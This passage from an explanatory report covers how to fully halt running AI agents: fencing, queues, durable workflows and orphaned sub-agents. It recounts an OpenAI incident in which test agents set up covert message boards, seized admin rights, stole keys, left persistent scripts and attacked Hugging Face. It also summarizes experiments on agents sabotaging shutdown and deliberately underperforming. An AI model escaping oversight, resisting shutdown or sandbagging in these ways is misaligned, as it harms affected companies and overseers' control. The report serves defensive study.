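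According to SUSE, which sells software for such clusters, a cluster that can't complete the fencing keeps trying indefinitely while all other operations wait. This can prolong an outage, but it avoids the risk of running two copies.

### The Xerox worms

Software that replaces its own lost copies is much older than cloud computing. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, which had more than 100 computers on one network. Each worm was a program made up of segments on different machines, and the segments regularly sent one another status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as lost, found an idle machine and copied the program onto it. Users could always reclaim a machine by restarting it, but the worm would then find another. The researchers designed the worms to replace lost segments, which differs from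 an AI agent replicating on its own initiative.

The worms were also vulnerable to split brain. If a network break separated the two segments of a worm, each treated the other as failed and added a new segment to replace it. When the connection returned, there were two worms of two segments each.

Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running one night, and by morning dozens of machines had crashed. If someone restarted one, the worm soon took it over and it crashed again. The researchers suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted. They could not tell which machines were still running the worm, and some of the available machines were in locked rooms.

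However, they had prepared for something like this. They used a separate control program to send a message across the network that stopped every running worm, but the worms had already left 100 crashed machines around the building.

The researchers had no list of copies, but the message worked without one. However, every surviving segment had to be connected to the network and able to act on the message. A segment too corrupted to respond would have kept running, so such a message would not count as fencing in a cluster manager.

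Shoch and Hupp also describe safeguards against copies that lost contact or multiplied. A segment that kept having trouble receiving reports from the others would shut itself down, on the assumption that it was the cause. A monitoring program called the "worm watcher" could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a set limit.

### Confirming that every copy is dead

To stop an agent, an engineer can do the first half of a failover, which is making sure the old copy is dead, without the second half, which is starting a new one. Fencing devices can often either reboot a machine or turn it off. A reboot may be enough for a cluster, but the engineer should turn the machine off, because its restart policies could bring a misbehaving agent back after a reboot.

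Pacemaker's conditions also rule out some plausible ways of stopping an agent, such as a stop message that the agent program has to read and obey, because this depends on the program working properly. Such a message is still worth sending first, as at Xerox, because it is fast and lets healthy copies finish cleanly. For copies that don't confirm, the engineer needs a method that doesn't depend on the agent program, such as ordering the cloud provider to power off the machine or revoking access to the payment account. Revoking access can also stop refunds from a copy that nobody has found, if every copy depends on the same account.

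The engineer should count a copy that doesn't respond as running until there is confirmation that it has stopped. Reporting "nine stopped, one unconfirmed" is more useful than reporting "refund agent stopped", because colleagues then know that someone still has to deal with the tenth copy.

The engineer can check for running replicas in the payment provider's log, which doesn't depend on the orchestrator. If all ten replicas share a key, a new request shows only that at least one is active; identifying which one requires separate keys. A lack of payments proves little, because a running copy may have no customers to serve. After the engineer revokes the keys, a rejected payment request would reveal a surviving copy, so the log is worth watching for some time after the stop.

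### Is a central list better than none?

Orchestrators cause some of these problems, but they also save engineers much of the work of finding running copies, which would be harder if scripts scattered across many machines had started them. On AWS, for example, a single command lists the machines in a group and their states. Such a list is more valuable with autoscaling, because the set of running copies can change within seconds and a list kept by hand would soon be wrong.

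Knight's losses are also evidence for central control. A technician had to copy the same code to eight servers, and the firm had no procedure for checking the result. An orchestrator that applied one desired state to all eight would probably have updated the last server or reported that it was out of date. At Xerox, the worm watcher recorded changes in each segment, and this record later helped the researchers work out what had gone wrong.

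The main danger is that engineers will trust the orchestrator's list too much. An engineer who sees a replica count of zero may stop looking for other copies, whereas one stopping a dozen scattered scripts knows there may be more. The count covers only one cluster, and it may omit a pod that is still running after a colleague force-deleted it. An orchestrator's records are least reliable when machines are losing contact, just as Knight's monitoring tool was least accurate when the firm most needed it.

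Central control is still better for most stops, because it reaches many copies quickly and narrows the search for the rest. The engineer should then compare the orchestrator's list with one from a separate source, such as the cloud provider's bill. The bill is slow, but it includes the machines the retailer is paying for in every region, whether or not an orchestrator manages them.

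## Queued tasks, saved progress and sub-agents that outlive the process

Even after every replica has stopped, the next program to start may resume their work from a queue of requests, a log of finished steps or a file of notes. Sub-agents on other machines may also still be running.

### Eight dead workers and 200 waiting tasks

Suppose the retailer keeps its refund requests in Amazon's queue service, SQS. When a replica collects a request, SQS hides it from the other replicas but doesn't delete it. The replica has to delete it after finishing the work. According to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*, a request that hasn't been deleted within a set period, 30 seconds by default, becomes visible again, and any replica can take it. A refund takes about a minute, so with the default, another replica could pick up a request while the first was still working on it. The retailer has therefore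 set the period to two minutes.

Suppose 200 requests are waiting, each of the ten replicas is working on one more, and an engineer kills eight replicas. The eight requests they were working on return to the queue within two minutes, so the remaining two replicas have 208 refunds to pay after finishing their current ones. At one refund a minute each, they need about an hour and three quarters. If the ReplicaSet controller replaces the eight killed replicas, all ten will finish in about 21 minutes.

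If an autoscaler follows the length of the queue, a backlog can bring workers back. In an agent platform from a freeCodeCamp tutorial, the autoscaler aims for one worker per five waiting tasks, up to a maximum of ten. A backlog of 200 tasks would call for 40 workers, so the autoscaler would start the maximum of ten.

If the engineer stops every replica and nothing restarts them, the requests stay in the queue. SQS keeps them for four days by default and 14 at most, according to KodeKloud's *AWS Certified Developer*, a set of training notes. If a colleague starts a single replica on the third day, it will start processing the whole backlog. With the default setting, SQS will have deleted the requests by the fifth day, including those from customers who are owed money.

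Other queue settings lose work instead of repeating it. RabbitMQ's *Consumer Acknowledgements and Publisher Confirms* describes an automatic mode in which a task counts as delivered as soon as the queue has sent it. If the worker is then killed, its unfinished tasks are lost. This mode also sets no limit on how many tasks a worker can hold at once, so most of the 200 tasks might have been lost when the eight replicas were killed.

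### Paying the same customer twice

The stopped replicas may already have sent payments for some of the eight requests that return to the queue. If a replica stopped after sending a payment but before deleting the request, the request still looks unprocessed, and the next replica to take it pays the customer again.

To guard against this, payment companies let the agent program attach a label called an idempotency key to a payment request. If the program sends the same request again with the same key, the company returns the earlier result and makes no new payment. This works only if the next replica can obtain the same key. If a replica generates a random key and keeps it only in memory, the key is lost when the replica stops, so Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises saving the key when a program retries across restarts. The retailer could also derive the key from the customer's request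 number, so that every replica produces the same one.

A long halt can outlast this protection. The older version of Stripe's interface keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then remove them, after which the same key can trigger a new payment. The newer version has a 30-day window. If the retailer stops its agent on Friday and restarts it on Monday, a key that would have prevented a second refund on Friday evening may no longer work. After the first 24 hours, Stripe advises looking up what happened to the original request instead of retrying it.

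Unlike ordinary payment software, the model may produce a different decision the second time. If the dead replica paid 40 dollars and the new decision is to pay 35, Stripe rejects the request because the same key arrives with a different amount. But if the new decision is to offer a store voucher, the request goes to a different service, where the payment key has no effect.

### Resuming from a log

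A queue records which tasks remain, and durable execution also records how far each one has got. Temporal, a durable execution product, has developers divide a program into a workflow, which sets out the order of the steps, and activities, which do the work that can fail, such as calling a model or making a payment.

Suppose the retailer runs its parcel tracker this way. The tracker asks the model how much to refund, waits for the parcel, and pays.

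1. A worker runs the workflow code. At the first step it sends a command to the Temporal service, which writes the step into a log, the Event History, and puts the activity in a queue.
2. A worker calls the model, which answers "400 dollars", and the service logs the answer. The workflow then starts its wait, which the service also logs.
3. An engineer kills the worker. The log survives, because the service keeps it in its own storage.
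4. Another worker runs the workflow code again from the top. Where the log already holds a result, the worker uses that result and doesn't repeat the step. It soon reaches the wait and carries on from there.

Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* shows a program that crashes halfway and still ends up with the same result as one that never crashed. Mistral AI, which develops language models, uses the same recovery method in its workflow product, according to the company's *Events*.

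This makes an agent harder to correct. If the 400 dollars should have been 40, the engineer might kill the worker, fix the model's instructions and start a new worker. For this parcel, though, the new worker reads "400 dollars" from the log instead of consulting the corrected model, and it pays that amount when the parcel arrives.

Temporal's reset command starts a new run from an earlier point in the log, using the current code. Resetting the tracker to the point before the model's answer would get a new decision from the model. But a reset discards the record of later steps without undoing them, so if the tracker has already paid, the new run can pay again.

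How much a restarted agent retains depends on how its developers divided the work. The freeCodeCamp tutorial puts the agent's entire loop of model and tool calls into one activity, which can be attempted up to five times, for up to 30 minutes each. If the agent crashes at the fifteenth step, the next attempt receives only the user's original goal and may repeat the first fourteen steps, including sending any emails. With smaller activities, the next attempt would repeat less work but keep more of the earlier decisions.

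### Retries that wait for the operator to relent

The Temporal service can't directly detect that a worker has crashed, so it relies on time limits, as Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures* explains. Each activity has a maximum duration, and a long one can also send regular progress signals called heartbeats. If the activity runs too long or a heartbeat doesn't arrive in time, the service schedules another attempt. A heartbeat can also record how far the work has got, for the next attempt to use.

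The service doesn't stop the old attempt, which may only have been slow, so two attempts can run at once. If both issue the refund and the old one reports back late, the service discards the late report, and the log would show one refund even though the customer had received two.

By default, Temporal retries a failed activity without limit, waiting one second at first and doubling the delay up to 100 seconds. If the engineer tries to stop the refunds by revoking the agent's payment key, each payment fails and Temporal keeps retrying it. Stripe doesn't store a result for a request it refused because of an invalid key, so the same request can succeed later. If the engineer restores the key a day later to let another program make payments, every refund still in its retry cycle would go through in less than two minutes. The freeCodeCamp tutorial configures Temporal not to retry authentication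 errors, and with that setting a refused key would end the task.

By default, an activity also has no limit on how long it can wait for a worker. Work that an engineer interrupted in March could resume in June if someone started a suitable worker and no other time limit had ended it.

Outside services also retry some operations themselves. When Stripe has an internal failure, it may return an error even though the payment went through. It later tries to reconcile failed operations and notifies the customer's systems of anything this creates. A refund that seemed to fail before the halt could therefore appear after it. If the retailer's software turns such notifications into new tasks, the agent will have more work waiting when it restarts.

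Schedules create new tasks as well. In the freeCodeCamp system, one extra field in a request makes the task recur, and Temporal schedules it without any other program. If the refund agent has a nightly job that looks for overdue refunds, emptying the queue at six in the evening removes today's tasks but not the one the schedule will add at midnight.

### Cancelling, terminating and pausing a workflow

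Temporal gives operators two ways to end a workflow: cancelling and terminating. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* distinguishes them by whether the program can clean up after itself. Cancelling sends the workflow a request to stop, and its code can undo earlier steps or notify a customer before closing. Terminating closes the workflow immediately, without notifying its code. Temporal's *Cancellation* compares cancelling to sending a process a termination signal and terminating to killing the process, and recommends cancelling in most cases.

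That recommendation is less clear-cut for a misbehaving agent. Code can ignore a cancellation, as a forum answer in *What’s the difference between a terminating a workflow or cancelling it?* notes. The clean-up can also do harm. Cancelling is better if the clean-up is a fixed routine that tells the customer the refund is delayed. But if the routine calls the model to decide what to do, the model gets another chance to act.

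An activity also receives a cancellation request only when it sends a heartbeat, and an activity that never sends one runs to the end. Workers hold back some heartbeats to reduce traffic, so with a heartbeat limit of 30 seconds, the request may arrive up to 24 seconds late.

Terminating the workflow doesn't necessarily interrupt an activity either. According to *Infinite retries handling*, another forum thread, activities already running when a workflow reaches its time limit continue until they next send a heartbeat or finish. Similarly, a payment under way when the engineer terminates a parcel tracker could still go through.

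A third option is to pause the workflow, which preserves it for later. According to Temporal's *Workflow Pause*, the service starts no new steps while a workflow is paused, but running activities and timers continue. If 50 parcel trackers have a rule to refund customers automatically after two weeks, and the engineer pauses them for a month, all 50 could pay as soon as someone resumes them. A cancellation sent during the pause takes effect only when the pause ends, whereas a termination works immediately. The engineer also has to pause each tracker separately, because there is no bulk command. Pausing a tracker doesn't pause schedules or the workflows it has started.

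### Notes for the next instance

Many agents keep notes or a memory file so they can continue a long job in a new session. Such a file isn't tied to a workflow or queue entry, so none of the commands above affects it. A refund agent might write, "Customers from the March sale are owed double. 60 still to pay." If a new instance reads this, it may resume the old goal even though the queue is empty and every earlier workflow has ended.

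The notes may also be somewhere the operator doesn't expect. OpenAI's agents, for example, exchanged messages on a board they had set up themselves during the July 2026 test.

Notes have a less predictable effect than an event log, because a model can read a note and disregard it, while a worker has to repeat the decisions recorded in a log. Changing the model's instructions may not be enough to correct its behavior if the notes contradict them. It is safer to start the new instance without the old notes file and let a person decide which entries to restore.

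### Orphaned sub-agents

A sub-agent that keeps working after its parent has stopped is what computer scientists call an orphan. Nelson (1981) examined the problem in *Remote Procedure Call*, a dissertation on programs that call procedures on other machines. If the calling machine crashes, the procedure it called may keep running. The caller may then recover and repeat the call while the orphan is still working on the first one.

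Nelson considered restarting the whole system unacceptable and preferred a method called extermination. Each machine stores a list of the machines it has called where it will survive a crash, and adds each new machine before sending it work. When a machine recovers from a crash, it tells the machines on its list to kill the work they were doing for it, and they pass the order on to the machines they had called. A program can also start an extermination when it gives up on a call, which is close to what an operator does when halting an agent.

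Extermination requires every machine in the chain to be reachable. Suppose a refund replica started a parcel tracker, and the tracker started another sub-agent to question the courier. If the tracker's machine is down, its list is unavailable, so nobody can order the courier agent to stop. Nelson acknowledged that an extermination might never finish for this reason.

One fallback was to put a time limit on every call. Another, called reincarnation, gives the whole system a numbered epoch and includes the number in every message. When an extermination fails, a machine declares a new epoch. Any machine that receives a message with a later number than its own kills the work it is doing for others and refuses calls with an earlier number. In a gentler version, the machine first checks whether the parent of each piece of work is still alive and kills only the orphans. The retailer could similarly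 stamp every task with a number and have its payment software refuse old ones. Raising the number would invalidate all 200 queued refunds, including the correct ones, and every sub-agent's pending payment, including payments from sub-agents nobody had found.

Nelson hadn't implemented these algorithms, and they were meant to clear away orphans so that the parent could safely restart, not to halt the work. The dissertation also considered adoption, in which the orphans finish their work and keep the results until the restarted parent repeats its calls and claims them. Nelson rejected this because the parent would have to save its state before each call, and the overhead seemed prohibitive. Durable execution now routinely does much the same thing. It makes agents reliable by finding a new parent for interrupted work, so an operator who wants the work to end has to cancel it explicitly.

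Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* determines what happens to a child workflow when its parent closes. Temporal can terminate the child (the default), request its cancellation, or abandon it, which leaves it running. The *childPolicy* setting in Amazon's workflow service offers the same three choices.

The default would break the parcel tracker, even though it seems well suited to a halt, because Temporal applies the policy when a parent completes normally as well as when it fails. The refund workflow finishes within a minute and the tracker may wait for days, so the default would terminate the tracker before any parcel arrived. The retailer therefore has to choose "abandon". By the time an engineer wants to stop the tracker, its parent has usually closed, and the engineer can find it only by searching for the tracker itself.

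### How to tell that the work has ended

Suppose the engineer checks the ten replicas at 6:00 and finds them all idle. At 6:01 a parcel arrives, and its tracker puts a payment request in the queue and finishes. At 6:02 the engineer checks the trackers and finds them idle too. Both observations were correct, but a replica is now paying a refund. A distributed task has ended only if, at a single moment, every worker is idle and no message is in transit, and checking the machines one after another doesn't establish that.

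Queue and workflow tools can make it hard to tell whether work is still running. An SQS queue with no visible messages may still have some that workers have collected but not deleted, which AWS counts separately. After a pause, Temporal doesn't indicate when all running activities have finished. Its event log doesn't show that an activity has started until it has succeeded or used up its retries, so the engineer has to query each workflow for pending work.

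The check becomes much easier if the engineer first closes every source of new work, including customers' requests, schedules, and the tool that lets the agent start sub-agents. If nothing can create a task, the number of unfinished tasks can only fall, and once it reaches zero it stays there.

### What to cancel and what to keep

Before maintenance, engineers usually drain a queue, which means letting the workers finish the tasks in it. Draining a misbehaving agent's queue would pay out the 200 wrong refunds, so the engineer should instead move the requests to a queue that no worker reads.

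| What survives | To make the halt last | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules | Disable them before clearing the tasks they created | Their settings |
| Queued requests | Move them out of the workers' reach | Every request, copied before the queue deletes it |
| Workflows and retries | Terminate them before restoring any revoked key | The event log |
| Abandoned sub-agents | Search for each one and terminate it | The record of what it was asked to do |
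| Notes and memory | Start new instances without them | A copy that no agent can read |
| Idempotency keys | Leave them in place | The keys and the payments they belong to |

Deleting all of this would be the surest way to prevent the agent from resuming, but it would also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The saved state also records which customers the agent has already paid, so an agent restarted without it might pay them again. But if operators leave everything in place, a routine restart could resume the old work.

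Copying the records to separate storage before clearing the live ones avoids most of this conflict, though it takes time. The workers have to stop first, because two running replicas would remove two requests a minute from the queue while the engineer copies it. Terminating a workflow suits an investigation better than deleting its data, since Temporal's log then also records who ended it and why. Cancelling the workflow leaves a similar entry, but the clean-up may change what the investigator wants to examine.

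Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully specified what an operator must preserve after a stop or when operation may resume. The retailer would therefore have to set its own rule. For example, it could prohibit restarting the agent until someone has compared the 210 interrupted requests with the payment provider's records and returned only the unpaid ones to the queue.

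## What happened when running agents had to be stopped

The best-documented attempt to stop misbehaving AI agents took place at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software, on tens of thousands of agents. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had already taken a server offline on 5 July, after earlier agents gained control of it, but that worked for less than three days. After the attack, OpenAI ended the test and began shutting down the models behind the agents, which it finished doing on 29 July.

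Two accounts, both published on 26 August, cover most of what is known. One is the technical report that OpenAI compiled from its own records. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their text. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. Their investigation covers events only up to 13 July, so the account of the final shutdown relies on OpenAI's own statements.

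### The alert on 27 June

The agents communicated by leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed an agent doing this in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. The leaders who handled the later security incident did not know how significant this was.

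On 27 June, a security tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, and within days they were running their own commands on it.

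The alert had worked, and the responders had identified the right source. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons for letting the run continue. A test of hacking ability produces a lot of activity that looks like an attack, which may have made this alert seem harmless.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic made the package server unavailable. Responders who investigated the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. That day they took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, steps that earlier evidence of misbehaviour had not prompted.

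### Why the message board came back

By 6 July, OpenAI had built a new package server, which erased the message board as a side effect. It had also removed the shared password that agents had used and blocked their known route to administrator rights. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The earliest agents in Wijk and colleagues' data started at about 21:00 that evening (all times are UTC). At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached a public website, and by 16:01 they had a new message board, this time with messages written in folder names.

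No restart policy or saved task brought the board back. The new server held none of the old messages, and the agent that founded the main board did not know that others had set up a smaller one a few hours earlier. But the model had survived the takedown, and OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply as training went on.

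The test also gave the agents a reason to look for help. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. After the takedown, OpenAI was again running persistent agents on impossible tasks with a shared server within reach. The new agents had the same training and the same problem as the old ones, and they arrived at a similar solution. Nothing had revived the old agents, and the new ones were not resisting a shutdown.

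For this reason, stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have been enough to prevent the attack. OpenAI would also have needed to delay the next run until it understood what the agents had been doing. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that US Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, called the decision to continue testing "reckless". OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

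### Most of the agents stop at once

The attack on Hugging Face peaked on 11 July. At about 01:30 the next morning, a large fraction of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Activity on the board fell sharply.

Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed these agents. Agents also stop when they use up their computation budget, but the agents had not discussed many of them running out at the same time, and the ones that stopped came from two batches with different start times. The researchers did not examine how the individual runs ended, and they don't know what the process was. OpenAI's technical report does not mention the event. A time limit or a machine failure could have stopped the agents, but no published evidence points to either.

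Nobody is known to have ordered the event that, if the researchers are right, did most to slow the attack. It left some agents running, and early on 13 July they copied private source code from Hugging Face. That morning, agents also stole the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign its access credentials.

### Cutting off access from outside

Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July by revoking their access. It also asked the cloud company Modal to remove them from a customer's container they had been using as a base. Hugging Face could do this without knowing whose agents they were. This ended the intrusion, but the agents kept running. One got an error message, concluded that the service was probably overloaded, and decided to wait for it to recover. It might well have continued if someone had restored its access, much like a workflow that keeps retrying a payment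 after an engineer revokes the key.

OpenAI could not have stopped everything from its side either. The agents had installed a script on some of Hugging Face's servers that checked a public file every five seconds for new commands and ran them. Even if OpenAI had killed all its agents, the script could have gone on checking the file until Hugging Face removed it. Both companies therefore had to act, but for a week neither knew that they were dealing with the same agents. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

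### The shutdown from 19 to 29 July

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool detected unusual use of accounts linked to the package server. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took full control of one of the underlying machines, and created another administrator account. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the delay went into working out what was happening and how much into carrying out the stop.

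The shutdown then widened from the test to the models.

| Date | What OpenAI halted | What was still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs | A full block on new runs |
| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all | Other work that used the same family of models |
| 23 July | Reported all workloads of that family shut down, and locked the model files | Remaining training and use of the main model |
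| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it | A version that the search had missed |
| 29 July | Found and shut down one more version | No further shutdowns reported |

These dates don't quite fit together, because if every workload had stopped by 23 July, little should have been left to stop two days later. OpenAI doesn't explain the overlap, although the later order also covered derived models. The version found on 29 July was a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved during training. It was receiving little traffic, which makes a copy less likely to be noticed. Like the server that Knight Capital's technician missed, it shows why the first report of a complete shutdown needs checking.

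Ending the agents' processes was a small part of the clean-up. In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories on the package server that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. The account an agent had created the previous afternoon lasted until 00:55, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the runs. OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster.

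### What the agents left behind

Some of the agents active on 19 July belonged to a separate test run, used a different model and had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. They found a signing key, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for forging credentials, all of which earlier agents had left in a part of the package server's storage that anyone could read. They used these to make themselves administrators. Killing every agent from the earlier runs on 13 July would not have prevented this, because the files would still have been there. OpenAI would have had to replace the key or clear the storage.

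Agents also deliberately passed their work to other agents. The agent that founded the message board met a newer agent that had the same task and far more of its budget left, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newer agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others, so the project continued even though a budget limit eventually stops each agent.

Some agents left scripts in their containers that ran after the agents had submitted an answer and shut down. The scripts were meant to detect the program that graded the answer and report on it to the message board, and a few succeeded. An operator who checked only whether the agent had ended would have missed these scripts.

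### The altered container image

From 9 July, agents also tried to get their code to run when containers started. A container starts from an image, a stored package of the software it will run. The agents planted an altered image in the package server's cache under a trusted image's name. If OpenAI's systems had then created or restarted a container that used that name, they could have fetched the altered image and run the agents' code automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

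Agents on the message board had also tried to force such a replacement. Each agent's task was to break into a target program that ran in a separate container. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left and asked them to crash their own targets, hoping the system would then load a modified version. Wijk and colleagues never saw this succeed, and they think the hope may have been unfounded. If the attempt did not work, the agent that crashed its target would almost certainly have failed its task.

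The altered image is the clearest point in the incident where a restart feature could have helped the agents. It also complicates recovery, because restarting from a compromised cache could bring an intruder back. Responders who restart a system to remove an intruder therefore need to know where the replacement software comes from.

### Containers that reset

The agents' own containers also reset from time to time, often in waves. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent memory, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent found messages it did not remember sending. Others began to back up their notes on the board so they could recover them after a reset. OpenAI redacted the details of how the resets worked and how often they happened.

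A reset of this kind is a poor substitute for a stop because the agent carries on from the earlier point and can catch up by reading what it and others have posted since. Resets also remove evidence. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after they found the board is missing from the transcripts for this reason. Some agents wanted to trigger a reset to erase the record of their cheating, but the researchers found no sign that any succeeded. One agent that volunteered to test a method apparently ended its own run permanently.

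Neither account of this incident describes an agent resisting shutdown, although models have done so in experiments. Several agents instead risked their own runs to gather information for the others. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to finish early, reasoning that its chances of success were "maybe already near zero".

### Infrastructure or judgement?

Orchestration played some part in the incident. Agents with access to Kubernetes used it to create pods, and responders had to block new test runs as well as end the current ones. But neither account attributes any of the delay in stopping the agents to a restart policy, an autoscaler or a resumed workflow.

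The longest delays came from people not knowing about the problem or not acting on it. The shutdown came nearly two months after someone at OpenAI first saw the message board. Staff investigated an alert in June but stopped the tests only after another alert 22 days later. OpenAI already used programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate with hindsight about what to look for.

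*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) argues that OpenAI repeatedly failed to monitor, detect and respond to the agents, even though everything happened on its own infrastructure and in something close to English. The dates largely support this. On 27 June, however, OpenAI's response failed even though detection had succeeded, so better monitoring alone would not have been enough.

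### How OpenAI changed its stopping rules

OpenAI's new 30-minute rule addresses that kind of decision. It applies to the most severe alerts, which page responders at any hour. If responders can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the page, they should pause the suspicious activity.

In June, the responders confirmed that agents were misusing the server but let the run continue. Under the new rule, a severe alert that turns out to be genuine should lead to a pause. The rule's effect depends largely on which alerts count as severe, and OpenAI was still developing those categories in August. A network scan during a hacking test might not count as severe.

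The rule could have paused the agents on 19 July half an hour after the alert, about two hours before they read the 956 passwords and keys. However, OpenAI describes the rule in connection with its reasoning monitors, and that day's alert came from a separate security tool.

Responders also need a quick way to find everything they have decided to pause. OpenAI is developing a tool that would halt tests across the company by workload type, agent type or individual test. It could shorten the search for active runs, but it can find only what the company's systems have labelled, which might not include the pods and accounts that agents created for themselves.

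OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. This would help if a responder is asleep, but not if they look at the evidence and decide to wait, as the staff did in June. Clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart may matter more in that case, and OpenAI says it is writing those too. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

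OpenAI also paused some aspects of training for two weeks, and its largest planned runs were still on hold when the pause ended, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause gave staff time to strengthen the systems before running the most capable models on them again. They had not had that time between the takedown on 5 July and the restart two days later.

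### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez gives a broader picture of how stops usually go than one well-documented case can, based on some 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. Two language models from different companies coded each incident independently, following a protocol Perez had fixed in advance. About 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis involved no stop.

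That figure includes incidents in which a stop was not possible, and probably others in which the harm was over before anyone noticed, so it does not measure how often attempts to stop AI fail. Case selection may also inflate it, because systems halted before they do damage are less likely to enter a collection of harmful incidents. Using two models helps guard against errors specific to one of them, but both may misread a vague news report in the same way.

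Perez analyzed what was missing in incidents where a stop was possible but did not happen. It was mostly the legal or institutional authority to act for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and agentic systems. The finding on agentic systems suggests that better stopping tools would help, though it does not identify restarts or scaling as the obstacle. OpenAI's experience fits that finding only partly. The company lacked a fast way to halt every run in July, but in June the staff judged that they did not need one.

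Companies that sell security or management software for AI agents also publish surveys on how many firms could stop a misbehaving agent. These surveys are weak evidence because the sellers benefit from alarming results and respondents usually report their confidence rather than the outcome of a test. On 6 July, someone at OpenAI could have truthfully answered that the company had taken a compromised server offline within a day of its failure, yet the agents had a new message board two days later.

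### Few public cases involve restarts or scaling

The features that orchestrators use to keep software running are central to very few public accounts of AI incidents. In OpenAI's case, the closest example is the altered image, which apparently never ran. 80,000 Hours lists several other incidents from 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. The published summaries of these cases explain where the agents went but don't mention restart policies or autoscalers.

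Stopped agents may come back more often than this record suggests. An engineer who kills an agent, sees it return and then sets the replica count to zero has lost only a few minutes and has little reason to publish an account of it. Incident reports also tend to cover how an agent caused harm in more detail than how people stopped it. OpenAI's technical report gives times to the minute for dozens of the agents' actions but only dates for the shutdown of the models.

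## Agents that resist shutdown or copy themselves

The evidence that AI agents resist shutdown comes mainly from experiments, since neither account of the OpenAI incident describes a case. In one series of experiments, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that some agents disabled a script meant to shut them down. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger instructions to allow the shutdown reduced this sabotage in most of the models but didn't eliminate it. The rate of sabotage also depended on where the instruction appeared. An instruction in the agent's prompt to allow shutdown is therefore a weak safeguard.

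### Tests that put pressure on the agent

Zhang and colleagues' own test covers 15 models from six developers, including several from late 2026. A simulated person raises a problem that involves the agent, and the agent learns from its tools how fixing the problem will affect it. The person then leaves the decision to the agent and says nothing more. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent has to file a safety report about its own faulty dose checks, and filing the report will lead to the agent's deactivation. A language model grades the agent's behaviour, and fixed rules check the log of tool calls to see whether the agent took the necessary step.

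Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation as an agent acting to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. Agents did this in 26.4 percent of 6,944 runs, and in 70 percent of those runs the person never got the outcome they needed. The rate of self-preservation ranged from 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61 percent, while its Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. A retailer that switched its refund agent to another model from the same company could therefore get very different behaviour.

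The definition is broad, so two models with similar rates can behave quite differently. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person in 43 percent of its cases. This counts as delay because the person had delegated the decision, but many operators would welcome it. In 46 percent of its cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted directly against the mechanism that would have removed it, for example by cancelling a scheduled shutdown.

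Agents often seemed to protect their work rather than themselves. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 percent of runs, but in 54 percent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Some resistance also depended on what would happen to the agent. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a short test in 24 percent of runs when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, compared with 5 percent when it would not.

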